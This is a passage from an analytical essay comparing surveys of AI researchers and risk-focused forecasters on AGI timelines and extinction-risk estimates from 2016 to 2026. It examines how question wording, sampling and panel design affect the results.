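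The survey's comparison of industry and academia can't show how much of the change came from a shift in who was surveyed. The median probability of extinction was 5% in both groups, and the median probability of extremely good outcomes was about 13% in industry and 10% in academia. But a researcher at OpenAI and one who forecasts demand for a supermarket chain would both count as industry, and the second may now be more likely to publish at these venues.

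## What other surveys of AI researchers found

Other teams have surveyed AI researchers with their own mailing lists and questions. None of the surveys below put the same question to the broad field before and after ChatGPT, so they can't quite show whether the changes in ESPAI are peculiar to it. Each measures opinion at one date, which is still a useful check on ESPAI's levels. One seems at first to contradict ESPAI badly, because only about 3% of the more than 4,000 AI researchers surveyed named existential risk as their main worry.

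### Whether current methods are enough

Surveys of AI researchers rarely ask for a date for human-level AI, but several ask whether today's methods could lead to it. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) put a version of this question to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that ChatGPT belongs to, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They counted 6,323 people who had written at least two papers for NLP's main venues in three years, and 327 of them (about 5%) replied. Many respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's professional association.

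Respondents had to agree or disagree with each statement, strongly or weakly, with no neutral option. Of those who took a side, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the survey left undefined. But only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. On average, respondents had expected 47% of their colleagues to agree. So six months before ChatGPT, most people in the part of the field closest to GPT-3 doubted that scaling would be enough. This fits ESPAI's result from the same summer, when the HLMI date had hardly moved since 2016.

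The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose conference is one of ESPAI's six venues, surveyed its community for a panel report on the future of AI research. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students and two thirds from academia (AAAI, 2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the main result on general intelligence, which is that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. The question covered all current approaches, although The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models.

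The 76% can be consistent with the ESPAI round of December 2024, in which the HLMI date moved to 2042, because ESPAI has no question about which methods will produce HLMI. A researcher who thinks current approaches will fall short can still expect somebody to find a better one within 18 years. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, only five years before ChatGPT came out.

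A small poll from October 2026 shows that some researchers combine these beliefs. Cybernews, a news site that covers cybersecurity, surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report on the poll, 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of respondents must have held both views (66% plus 52% is 118%). Cybernews defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier to achieve than HLMI, so its dates can't be compared directly with ESPAI's.

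### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

In the same 2022 survey, Michael and colleagues asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. AI Impacts opened its 2022 survey at about the same time, and 48% of its respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

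The figure from the NLP researchers is 12 points lower, even though their statement seems easier to agree with. A nuclear war is less bad than extinction, and calling something plausible seems to commit a person to less than giving it a 10% chance. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Some of it may come from who replied, but the wording probably matters too. The statement refers to "decisions" by AI systems, and some respondents objected that such decisions always trace back to people. It also covers only this century, and respondents had to decide for themselves how probable something must be to count as plausible.

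Other respondents said they would have agreed with a statement about something less extreme than nuclear war. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates how many researchers are seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts. That is reasonable for negative impacts in general, but these responses don't show that more researchers worry about a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war.

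The NLP survey also found more concern among women (46% agreed) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%). Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be pessimistic about future technology because current AI systems already harm them disproportionately. In ESPAI, however, women expected less extreme outcomes than men. A change in the share of women among respondents could therefore raise measured concern in one survey and lower it in another.

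The first of the later surveys took place four months after GPT-4's release, when the polling company Generation Lab surveyed computer science professors at leading American universities between 14 July and 6 August 2023. Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) reports 213 respondents, while Generation Lab's *A.I. Experts Survey* reports 218. About one in five said that AI would "definitely" stay under human control. The rest were split between those who thought it would probably stay under control and those who thought it would probably or definitely escape.

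If that split was roughly even, about 40% of the professors expected AI to escape human control, which would be alarming. But Cyrus Beschloss, Generation Lab's chief executive, took the survey to mean that most of the smartest people in the debate weren't concerned about "a human-crushing AI". Both readings could be right if some of the professors were imagining a milder loss of control, such as software that spreads faster than anyone can regulate it. The professors weren't asked how bad the result would be, so their answers can't be converted into an estimate of extinction risk.

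The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked about harm more directly a year later. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,013 experts living in the United States, conducted between 14 August and 31 October 2024. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so the sample is broader than ESPAI's. One in five experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, and 46% thought it unlikely. Among the American public, 35% thought such harm extremely or very likely and 18% unlikely.

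These answers are compatible with ESPAI's extinction estimates. People naturally call a 10% chance "unlikely", so a researcher who gave AI Impacts that estimate could have been among Pew's 46%. Respondents' general outlook was also similar in the two surveys. In Pew's, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States and 15% a negative one. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

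McClain and colleagues report that the American public has become more concerned about AI since 2021, based on comparisons with earlier Pew surveys. They have only one survey of experts, taken almost two years after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show how experts' views changed.

### What researchers name as their main worry

A result from a team at University College London seems to contradict ESPAI. O'Donovan and colleagues collected the names of people who had posted AI papers to a preprint server since 2020 and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The team ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment. The paper's 7.6% response rate counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited.

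One of the questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words. The researchers sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, and 3.4% fell under existential risk. Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, later wrote an article about this result titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

However, with so many categories, no worry could get a large share. The most common, malicious use, got only 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Worries about advanced AI also fell into several categories, including alignment and control (4.0%), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, slightly more than malicious use.

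The true share of researchers whose main worry is a catastrophe from advanced AI is probably well below 12%. Each answer could fall into up to three categories, so adding the categories together counts some people more than once. Some answers also barely expressed a worry, such as "I think the most interesting one is AGI." Still, the choice of categories greatly affects how rare the concern looks.

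Among the 51% of respondents who agreed that AGI is inevitable, 5% named worries about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. If timelines became shorter after ChatGPT, such worries might therefore have become more common. But O'Donovan and colleagues had no earlier survey to compare with, and people who already worried about existential risk may have been more inclined to believe that AGI is inevitable.

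Other surveys also find that researchers put nearer problems first. Generation Lab surveyed professors again from 25 to 30 October 2023, starting the day after ESPAI closed. The company builds its list from university staff pages and pays people who complete the survey, according to its method page, *AI Expert Survey*, which gives no response rate. Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) reports that when the 216 professors had to choose one priority for regulation, 34% chose misinformation and 20% chose national security. It gives no result on extinction or loss of control, so the two Generation Lab surveys don't show how views on those risks changed, even over three months.

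In Pew's survey, 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, but only 25% about job losses. ESPAI's respondents worried more about false information than about AI systems with the wrong goals, so their concerns were much like those of respondents to other surveys.

### Giving 10% and worrying about something else

Asking researchers what worries them most does not measure how likely they think human extinction is. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years, or about 0.2% a year if spread evenly. She also sees fake videos of politicians every week and is certain that there will be more. If asked what worries her most, she may well say misinformation, because it is already happening and she knows people who believed the videos.

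The wording of the question also matters, because people asked for "one thing" report only their top worry. If every researcher had ranked extinction a close second, the survey would have recorded 0%. Portfolio also argues that the 3% does not refute ESPAI, since someone can consider an extreme risk far from negligible while worrying more about other problems day to day.

Many AI scientists seem to hold mixed views of this kind. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, which had a response rate of 8%. Of those scientists, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share of the public that did.

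A serious objection to this explanation is that a 10% chance of killing eight billion people is an average of 800 million deaths, far more than almost anyone expects from misinformation. A researcher who took her own 10% literally and ranked dangers by expected deaths would have to put extinction first. So either researchers rank their worries in another way, perhaps by how close or certain the problem is, or many of the 10% answers were given without much thought. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist whom Scientific American interviewed about ESPAI, suspects that most respondents aren't analysing the risk carefully.

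In ESPAI's last two rounds, roughly half of the answers to the extinction questions were 10% or more, but at most 12% of the London team's respondents named a worry about advanced AI. If both surveys describe the field correctly, at least three quarters of the researchers who give 10% or more must name something else as their main worry.

The Cybernews poll asked the same 103 people how likely an AI catastrophe is and what the main danger from AI is. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the poll. But only 20% named misaligned AI as the main danger of the next ten years, while 38% named human misuse and 28% named structural effects such as the concentration of power. Even if everyone who named misalignment also gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, about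 half of the people who gave that chance named something else.

That makes the figure of three quarters more believable, especially since the London survey asked people to come up with a worry themselves. With only 103 respondents, though, each of these shares could be off by several percentage points. Some of the people who chose misuse may also have had the same catastrophe in mind, because Cybernews counted developing biological weapons as misuse, in which case their main danger and the 10% would be the same worry.

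The table puts these results next to ESPAI's.

| Survey | Date | What the researchers said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible this century | 36% |
| ESPAI | October 2023 | At least a 10% chance of extinction or similar | about 46% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Existential risk is my main worry | 3% |
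| McClain and colleagues | August–October 2024 | Major harm within 20 years is extremely or very likely | 20% |
| ESPAI | December 2024 | At least a 10% chance of extinction or similar | 51% |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | At least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century | over 40% |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | Misaligned AI is the main danger of the next ten years | 20% |

The share of researchers who fear a catastrophe depends much more on the question than on the date. Because the surveys asked different questions, the 36% from 2022 and the 3% from 2024 don't show that fear fell after ChatGPT, and a higher figure in 2026 doesn't show that it then rose.

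The 3% is therefore consistent with ESPAI's figure for how many researchers take extinction seriously, but it would fit equally well if only a fifth of researchers gave extinction a 10% chance. A survey would have to ask the same large random sample both questions to settle this.

The two teams also disagree about what to ask researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point to AI Impacts' focus on existential risk, but they have their own position, and present their 3% as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term risk in AI safety. Their open question about one main worry was likely to produce a low number for any particular danger.

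### Signs of movement since 2024

The London survey is more than two years old, and Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that it came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two studies published in 2026 might show whether opinion has changed since.

GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 experts judged 24 types of risk. They gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe without new safeguards. But these experts specialise in assessing AI risk, so their estimates are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The study's definition of catastrophe was also far milder than ESPAI's, since more than $100 billion in financial losses was enough.

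In the Cybernews poll, 39% of respondents wanted to slow development of the most advanced AI and another 16% wanted to pause it temporarily. In ESPAI's December 2024 round, 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The gap of about 21 points is roughly twice the margin of error for a sample of 103, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But Cybernews asked specifically about frontier systems and offered a pause as an option. Its respondents also answered soon after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over fears of human extinction.

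The poll's results on the chance of catastrophe, however, were close to ESPAI's. The most similar ESPAI question was about extinction within 100 years, and in October 2023, 41% of those who answered it gave at least a 10% chance. Three years later, slightly more than 40% of the Cybernews respondents gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe this century.

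## How risk-focused groups moved over the same years

The risk-focused communities' forecasts also moved a long way after 2022, so the gap between their dates and the broad field's did not narrow by a year for every year the field's date moved earlier.

### Dates before ChatGPT

Ajeya Cotra had only recently adopted the 2040 forecast used as the risk-focused date in the mid-2022 comparison. Her median was about 2050 in 2020, when she finished a long report on how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The field's date was almost the same in 2016 and 2022, so it was presumably near 2060 in 2020. In that case the gap between the two dates was about 10 years in 2020, and it doubled by 2022 because Cotra revised her forecast before the field did.

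The top reason on her list for the ten-year change was a lower bar for what AI would need to do, rather than a new AI system. She had been imagining AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She came to think that automating most machine learning research would be enough, because such AI could speed up the development of everything else. She also noted that progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' predictions. On the other hand, she was surprised that companies had not done more with language models, such as selling assistants that write emails. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, so it was new evidence for her too.

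Metaculus, a website where anyone with an account can make forecasts, is a useful comparison because nobody recruits its users for their views on AI risk. In notes from a 2022 forecasting tournament, published by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, one team observed that the Metaculus date for AGI had moved 15 years earlier within months, to 2042. The team attributed the change to new models such as the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. By 31 October 2022 the date was 2040, the same as Cotra's. A table from early 2023 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives 2039.

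Metaculus users made their largest shift before ChatGPT, and the field made one of about the same size a year later. In 2022, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety guessed that under a fifth of Metaculus users had done the equivalent of reading Carlsmith's report on the case for AI risk. This suggests people could reach an early date by following AI news, without being especially worried. But Metaculus users were not independent of the risk-focused communities. The tournament team that cited Metaculus also cited Cotra's new forecast as a reason for early dates, and Metaculus users could read that forecast too.

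Hadshar reports that on the same 31 October, the tournament's superforecasters had a median of 2060 for a similar milestone, 14 years later than its experts' median of 2046. The gap between Cotra and the field was 20 years.

In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years (Samotsvety, 2022). On 21 January 2023, eight members forecast the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving, with answers ranging from 2034 to 2060 and averaging 2041 (Samotsvety, 2023). That average implies roughly a 50% chance within 20 years. The group attributed the change to more time spent thinking and to experience with the latest systems.

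Samotsvety had also changed its definition of AGI. In September, AGI meant AI that could cheaply replace human labor or transform the world as much as that would. In January, it meant AI that even judges trying hard could not reliably tell from a well-informed person. In Hadshar's figures, the superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 under the labor-replacing definition. If changing the definition can matter more than adding 20 years, it could account for Samotsvety's whole increase.

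### How worried these groups already were

Two polls of people who work on AI risk, nine months apart, produced very different estimates. In August 2020, 75 people at AI safety and governance organisations put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people at similar organisations and received 44 replies. The median estimate of the risk from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended was 30%, and the mean was about 40%.

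Differences in the questionnaires and in who answered them probably account for part of the threefold rise in risk estimates over nine months. The 2020 form had people choose from a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, while Bensinger let them type any number. Five of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the earlier poll. MIRI's staff gave a mean of 80%, and OpenAI's gave about 21%.

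Bensinger also asked about a broader outcome than extinction, a future whose overall value is "drastically less than it could have been". One respondent pointed out that this could describe a future far better than the present. The median answer to Bensinger's other question, on the risk from too little technical safety research, was 20%. Bensinger, who worked in the field himself, had earlier predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a similar claim more than a 10% chance. Of the 19 researchers from those organisations who replied, 11 (58%) did.

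In Samotsvety's 2022 forecast, eleven forecasters gave a combined 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Five of them had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement whose members often work on AI risk, before they joined the group. Those five gave a combined 14%, even though the group's members had discussed the same report on AI risk together. The difference is consistent with a selection effect, but 14% is still well above the field's 5%, which suggests that something besides prior involvement raised these estimates. However, the 14% is based on only three people's answers, because the method drops the highest and lowest.

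### The summit of February 2026

In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders working on existential risk, gave forecasts that the organisers later published. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the mean was 2034. Half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The latest was 2045, only three years after the date in the field's combined HLMI forecast from December 2024.

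The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. They told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, as AI Impacts does. Several respondents said that including physical jobs made their dates later. One said their date would have been one to three years earlier if only computer work had counted.

The attendees' median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. A quarter of them gave 14% or less, and nine gave 70% or more. The question did not mention AI, so these figures also include other risks, such as nuclear war.

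The guest list affects both results. People who expect AGI to be distant or harmless rarely become leaders in this field, and the organisers acknowledge that the list leaned towards the effective altruist view of existential risk. The published figures also exclude anyone who did not agree to share their answers.

### Still shorter forecasts in autumn 2026

By the autumn, several prominent people expected dramatic events much sooner than before. In November, the magazine Mother Jones quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as saying that an intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all". In January, his 80% range for superintelligence had started at 2027. Cotra, now at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

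Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. In September he had already warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

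This evidence does not justify replacing the summit's 2033 estimate with 2027, because a "reasonable chance" may be far below 50% and journalists look for the most striking quotations. Mother Jones describes these views as expecting the extreme risks sooner than the community's consensus, which placed them a few years away rather than a few months.

The evidence for alarm was also mixed. METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models, but Anthropic redacted the most important data. OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models.

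Risk estimates from current and former employees of AI companies also varied. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes the nonprofit Palisade Research's interviews with twelve of them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. The field's median in December 2024 was also 10%. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative.

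### The gap in dates

We can compare risk-focused groups with the wider field before and after the field's jump. The risk-focused groups' timelines come from Cotra and the summit, and their risk estimates come from Bensinger's poll and the summit.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Field, 50% date for HLMI | 2060 (mid-2022) | 2042 (December 2024) |
| Risk-focused, 50% date | 2040 (mid-2022) | 2033 (February 2026) |
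| Gap in years | 20 | 9 |
| Field, remaining wait | 37 years | 18 years |
| Risk-focused, remaining wait | 18 years | 7 years |
| Ratio of waits | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Field, median risk | 5% (mid-2022) | 10% (December 2024) |
| Risk-focused, median risk | 30% (May 2021) | 25% (February 2026) |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The gap between the field's forecast and the risk-focused groups' forecast shrank from 20 years (2060 versus 2040) to 9 years (2042 versus 2033). The field's expected wait fell by about half, from 37 years to 18, while the risk-focused groups' wait fell by about 60%, from 18 years to 7. The ratio of the two waits therefore rose from about 2.1 to about 2.6. The gap in years could have narrowed because both groups responded to the same news.

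The rise in the ratio is much less certain than the fall in years. The later dates come from surveys fourteen months apart, and each wait starts from its own survey. Counting both waits from February 2026 gives a ratio of 16/7, or about 2.3. That still assumes the field's date stayed at 2042 for those fourteen months, although it had come forward by five years in the previous fourteen. If it had come forward another five years, to 2037, the field's wait would have been 11 years and the ratio 1.6. A shift of only about two years would have brought the ratio below its 2022 level.

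The difference in definitions has the opposite effect. Cotra had come to think that automating machine learning research would be enough for transformative AI, while the summit's AGI also has to do most physical jobs. If a date comparable to hers were 2031, two years before the summit's, the risk-focused groups' wait would be 5 years. A field date of 2037 makes the field's wait 11 years, so the ratio is 11/5 = 2.2, almost exactly what it was in 2022. Both corrections are guesses, so the match is partly luck, but it shows that the data fit an unchanged ratio quite well.

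HLMI may also be the wrong milestone to use for the field. The summit's definition is worded more like full automation of labor (FAOL), although it requires only 90% of jobs. With the field's FAOL dates, the gap fell from 124 years to 65, while the ratio rose from 142/18 ≈ 7.9 to 74/7 ≈ 10.6. The gap is very large on this definition, but the gap and the ratio each moved in the same direction as they did with HLMI.

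Researchers can appear to have shorter timelines than risk-focused groups when a poll defines AGI more loosely. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, which Playtech reports, 47% of researchers thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within two years, and another 19% said three to five years. The median answer was therefore between 2029 and 2031, earlier than the summit's 2033. But the poll's definition of AGI was so much looser than the summit's that the comparison doesn't show that researchers expected AGI sooner than the people who worry about AI.

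Comparing only the endpoints could also miss a temporary catch-up by the field. In October 2023, the field's date was 2047, only six years after the date Samotsvety gave that January. Treating the two forecasts as simultaneous gives waits of 24 and 18 years, a ratio of 1.3. The field may have closed much of the proportional gap in 2023, and the risk-focused groups may then have widened it again as newer models arrived. However, Samotsvety made its forecast before GPT-4, and its members might have given an earlier date by October.

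The gap in calendar years still narrows under all of these corrections except the Cybernews definition, which changes what the field is forecasting. The narrowing doesn't depend on Cotra alone, because around the end of 2022 Metaculus and Samotsvety forecast nearly the same date as she did. The field's forecasts have probably moved since December 2024, and accounting for that would make the gap smaller still.

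The risk-focused communities most likely changed their expectations too. If they had kept a date of 2040, it would have been 14 years away in February 2026, not 7. They therefore can't have already accounted for everything that AI systems showed between 2022 and 2026, and the field was not just moving toward a view that had stayed the same. Whether the field moved proportionally further is still unclear.

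### The gap in risk

The field's 5% estimate of catastrophe corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, and Bensinger's 30% to odds of 3 to 7, about eight times as high. The later estimates were 10% for the field and 25% for the risk-focused group. Those are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 3, so the risk-focused odds were then three times as high.

The odds implied by machine learning researchers' risk estimates roughly doubled. If the risk-focused group had read the same evidence in the same way, its median would have gone from 30% to just under 48%, but it was 25%. Taken at face value, this suggests that machine learning researchers learned something the risk-focused group already knew.

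The result depends too heavily on the starting figures. If the August 2020 poll's median of 10% replaces Bensinger's 30%, the earlier gap is only 0.7, so the gap grew. A small shift in answers could also have produced the apparent doubling of the field's median. If that median had stayed at 5%, the gap in 2026 would have been 1.8.

Means, unlike medians, don't jump between round numbers, but they don't settle whether the gap narrowed either. The field's mean on the general extinction question was about 16% in 2023 and 18.3% in 2024. The risk-focused means were 40% in Bensinger's poll and 34% at the summit, so the gap in log-odds fell from 1.3 to 0.8. But excluding MIRI's staff and the people who gave no affiliation lowers the mean in Bensinger's poll to 28% and the earlier gap to 0.7, slightly smaller than the later one.

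Bensinger's respondents could count any drastic loss of future value through AI, with no deadline. The summit's respondents had to consider extinction or disempowerment before 2100, but from any cause. These differences alone could explain the fall from 30% to 25%, so it is unclear whether risk-focused groups' estimates of AI risk rose or fell.

The difference in the level of the estimates is easier to trust. Three quarters of the summit's attendees gave at least 14%, while about half of the researchers in ESPAI's December 2024 round gave less than 10%. Non-AI risks probably explain some of this difference, but the summit's 2100 deadline should have lowered its estimates relative to ESPAI's, since most ESPAI answers were to questions without a deadline.

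## Evidence from individuals: repeat respondents, changes of mind and exposure to arguments

All the comparisons so far set one group's average against another's, or against an average from a different year. Such an average can move because people change their minds or because different people answer, and a study has to follow individuals to tell these apart. Suppose two surveys are the same size and a share s of the people in each answered both. Then

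change in average = s × (average change among people who answered twice) + (1 − s) × (average of the joiners − average of the leavers),

where the joiners answered only the second survey and the leavers only the first. Say the average risk estimate rises from 10% to 12% and 80% of people answered both times. Those people may have raised their estimates by 2.5 points, with joiners no more worried than leavers. Or none of them changed their minds, and the joiners' average is ten points above the leavers'. ESPAI measures only the left-hand side of the equation. A panel also measures the change among people who answered twice.

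The 2022 forecasting tournament from which Hadshar took the superforecasters' and experts' dates illustrates the problem. Its AI experts gave a median 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. When the organisers asked again in a survey between November 2022 and February 2023, the median was 5%. The drop is weak evidence that ChatGPT, which came out during those months, made experts doubt explosive growth. Only five experts had answered the question in the tournament and 23 answered it in the survey, so at least 18 of the 23 had given no earlier forecast. The superforecasters were a larger group both times, and their median went from 2.75% to 3%.

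Panels have their own problems. People drop out, and those who stay may be unusually interested in the subject. Being asked a question can also make someone think about it, which may by itself change their second answer.

### Two panels

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe what they believe was the first panel of AI forecasters. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 round of ESPAI. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to a 2016 forecast of HLMI. All 49 people had published at NeurIPS or ICML, so they belong to the broad field.

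Their combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. About three of those 14 years are the time that passed between the surveys. The rest could be chance, because the change was not statistically significant in such a small group.

Only 14% of the people who replied had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, and researchers who studied in Asia tend to give much earlier dates. If Zhang and colleagues had compared two separate samples, this difference would have made the second date later even if nobody had changed their mind. It can't have that effect in their panel, because they compared each person's forecast with the same person's earlier one.

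Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of NeurIPS and ICML authors, who gave a date of 2060. All the 2016 respondents together had given 2058 when analysed in the same way. Taken literally, this means the researchers from 2016 were moving later while the field's date barely changed, so newer researchers must have offset the shift by giving earlier dates. I would not put much weight on that inference, though.

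The fresh sample's definition required machines to outperform the median paid worker on only 90% of economically relevant tasks, while the panel kept the original "every task". This difference probably explains part of the gap between 2060 and 2076.

The fresh sample did, however, expect AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, about 25 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had predicted. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may be the reason. Progress before GPT-3 had apparently changed researchers' forecasts for writing but not for HLMI.

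The 2019 survey, which ran between the first two ESPAI rounds, also asked about risk. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2% among the 373 people who answered, compared with 5% in both 2016 and 2022. Researchers may have become less worried and then more worried again, but medians also jump easily between round numbers.

This panel ended three years before ChatGPT, so it can't show who changed their mind in 2023, but it is useful as a baseline. Between 2016 and 2019, the same respondents' forecasts moved later, if they changed at all, so spending more years in the field and answering the question again don't seem to produce earlier dates by themselves.

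The other panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in the summer of 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, runs it and sends members new questions every month. At launch, LEAP had about 340 experts, including 76 computer scientists and another 76 people who worked in the AI industry. The rest were economists and policy specialists, so fewer than half of the experts could belong to the broad field. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

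In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave for the first time (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Panelists gave probabilities for how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 includes agriculture, and level 10 includes the rise of humans. The table shows the average expected level among people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

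| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far as the experts, so the gap narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17. The same people answered both times, so new members can't have caused this. The narrowing is roughly what we would expect under the information explanation if the experts already knew more about what AI could do. But the question is about importance, and a technology as important as the rise of humans could be wonderful or fatal, so the result is weak evidence about risk.

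The averages also don't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. A repeated cross-section would have shown only the small net rise. Either people drew opposite lessons from the same nine months, or some had forgotten their first answer and came up with a new one.

Despite the title of its report, the institute has no earlier AGI date from the panel to compare with the new one. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. When the 20% chance that it doesn't happen is included, the experts' other answers imply a 50% chance by about 2057. That is 15 years later than the field's HLMI date from December 2024, although LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't require physical work.

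One reason may be that the question is about when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, which is not the same as when it will arrive. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks her colleagues will argue about it for another ten years should answer 2045.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, raised a related objection to a question from the first wave. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, then forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match. The institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability experts gave it. But someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure, so a predicted vote share can't be read as a probability.

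Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the format, replying that it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts on questions that have no objective answer. The institute nevertheless changed its wording, and now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose rapid progress. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for a probability.

Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario is ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Murphy replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Some of the experts' disagreement about the future may therefore come from having different information about what AI can do today.

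### Hinton, Bengio and other converts

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio announced two of the best-known changes of mind. When Hinton left Google in May, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. In July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could take only a few years or decades.

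Both men had spent their careers in the broad field, so their views can't be explained by their having joined a risk organisation as students. They also knew the technology as well as anyone. Their statements are good evidence that an expert can change his mind about timelines when he sees a better system.

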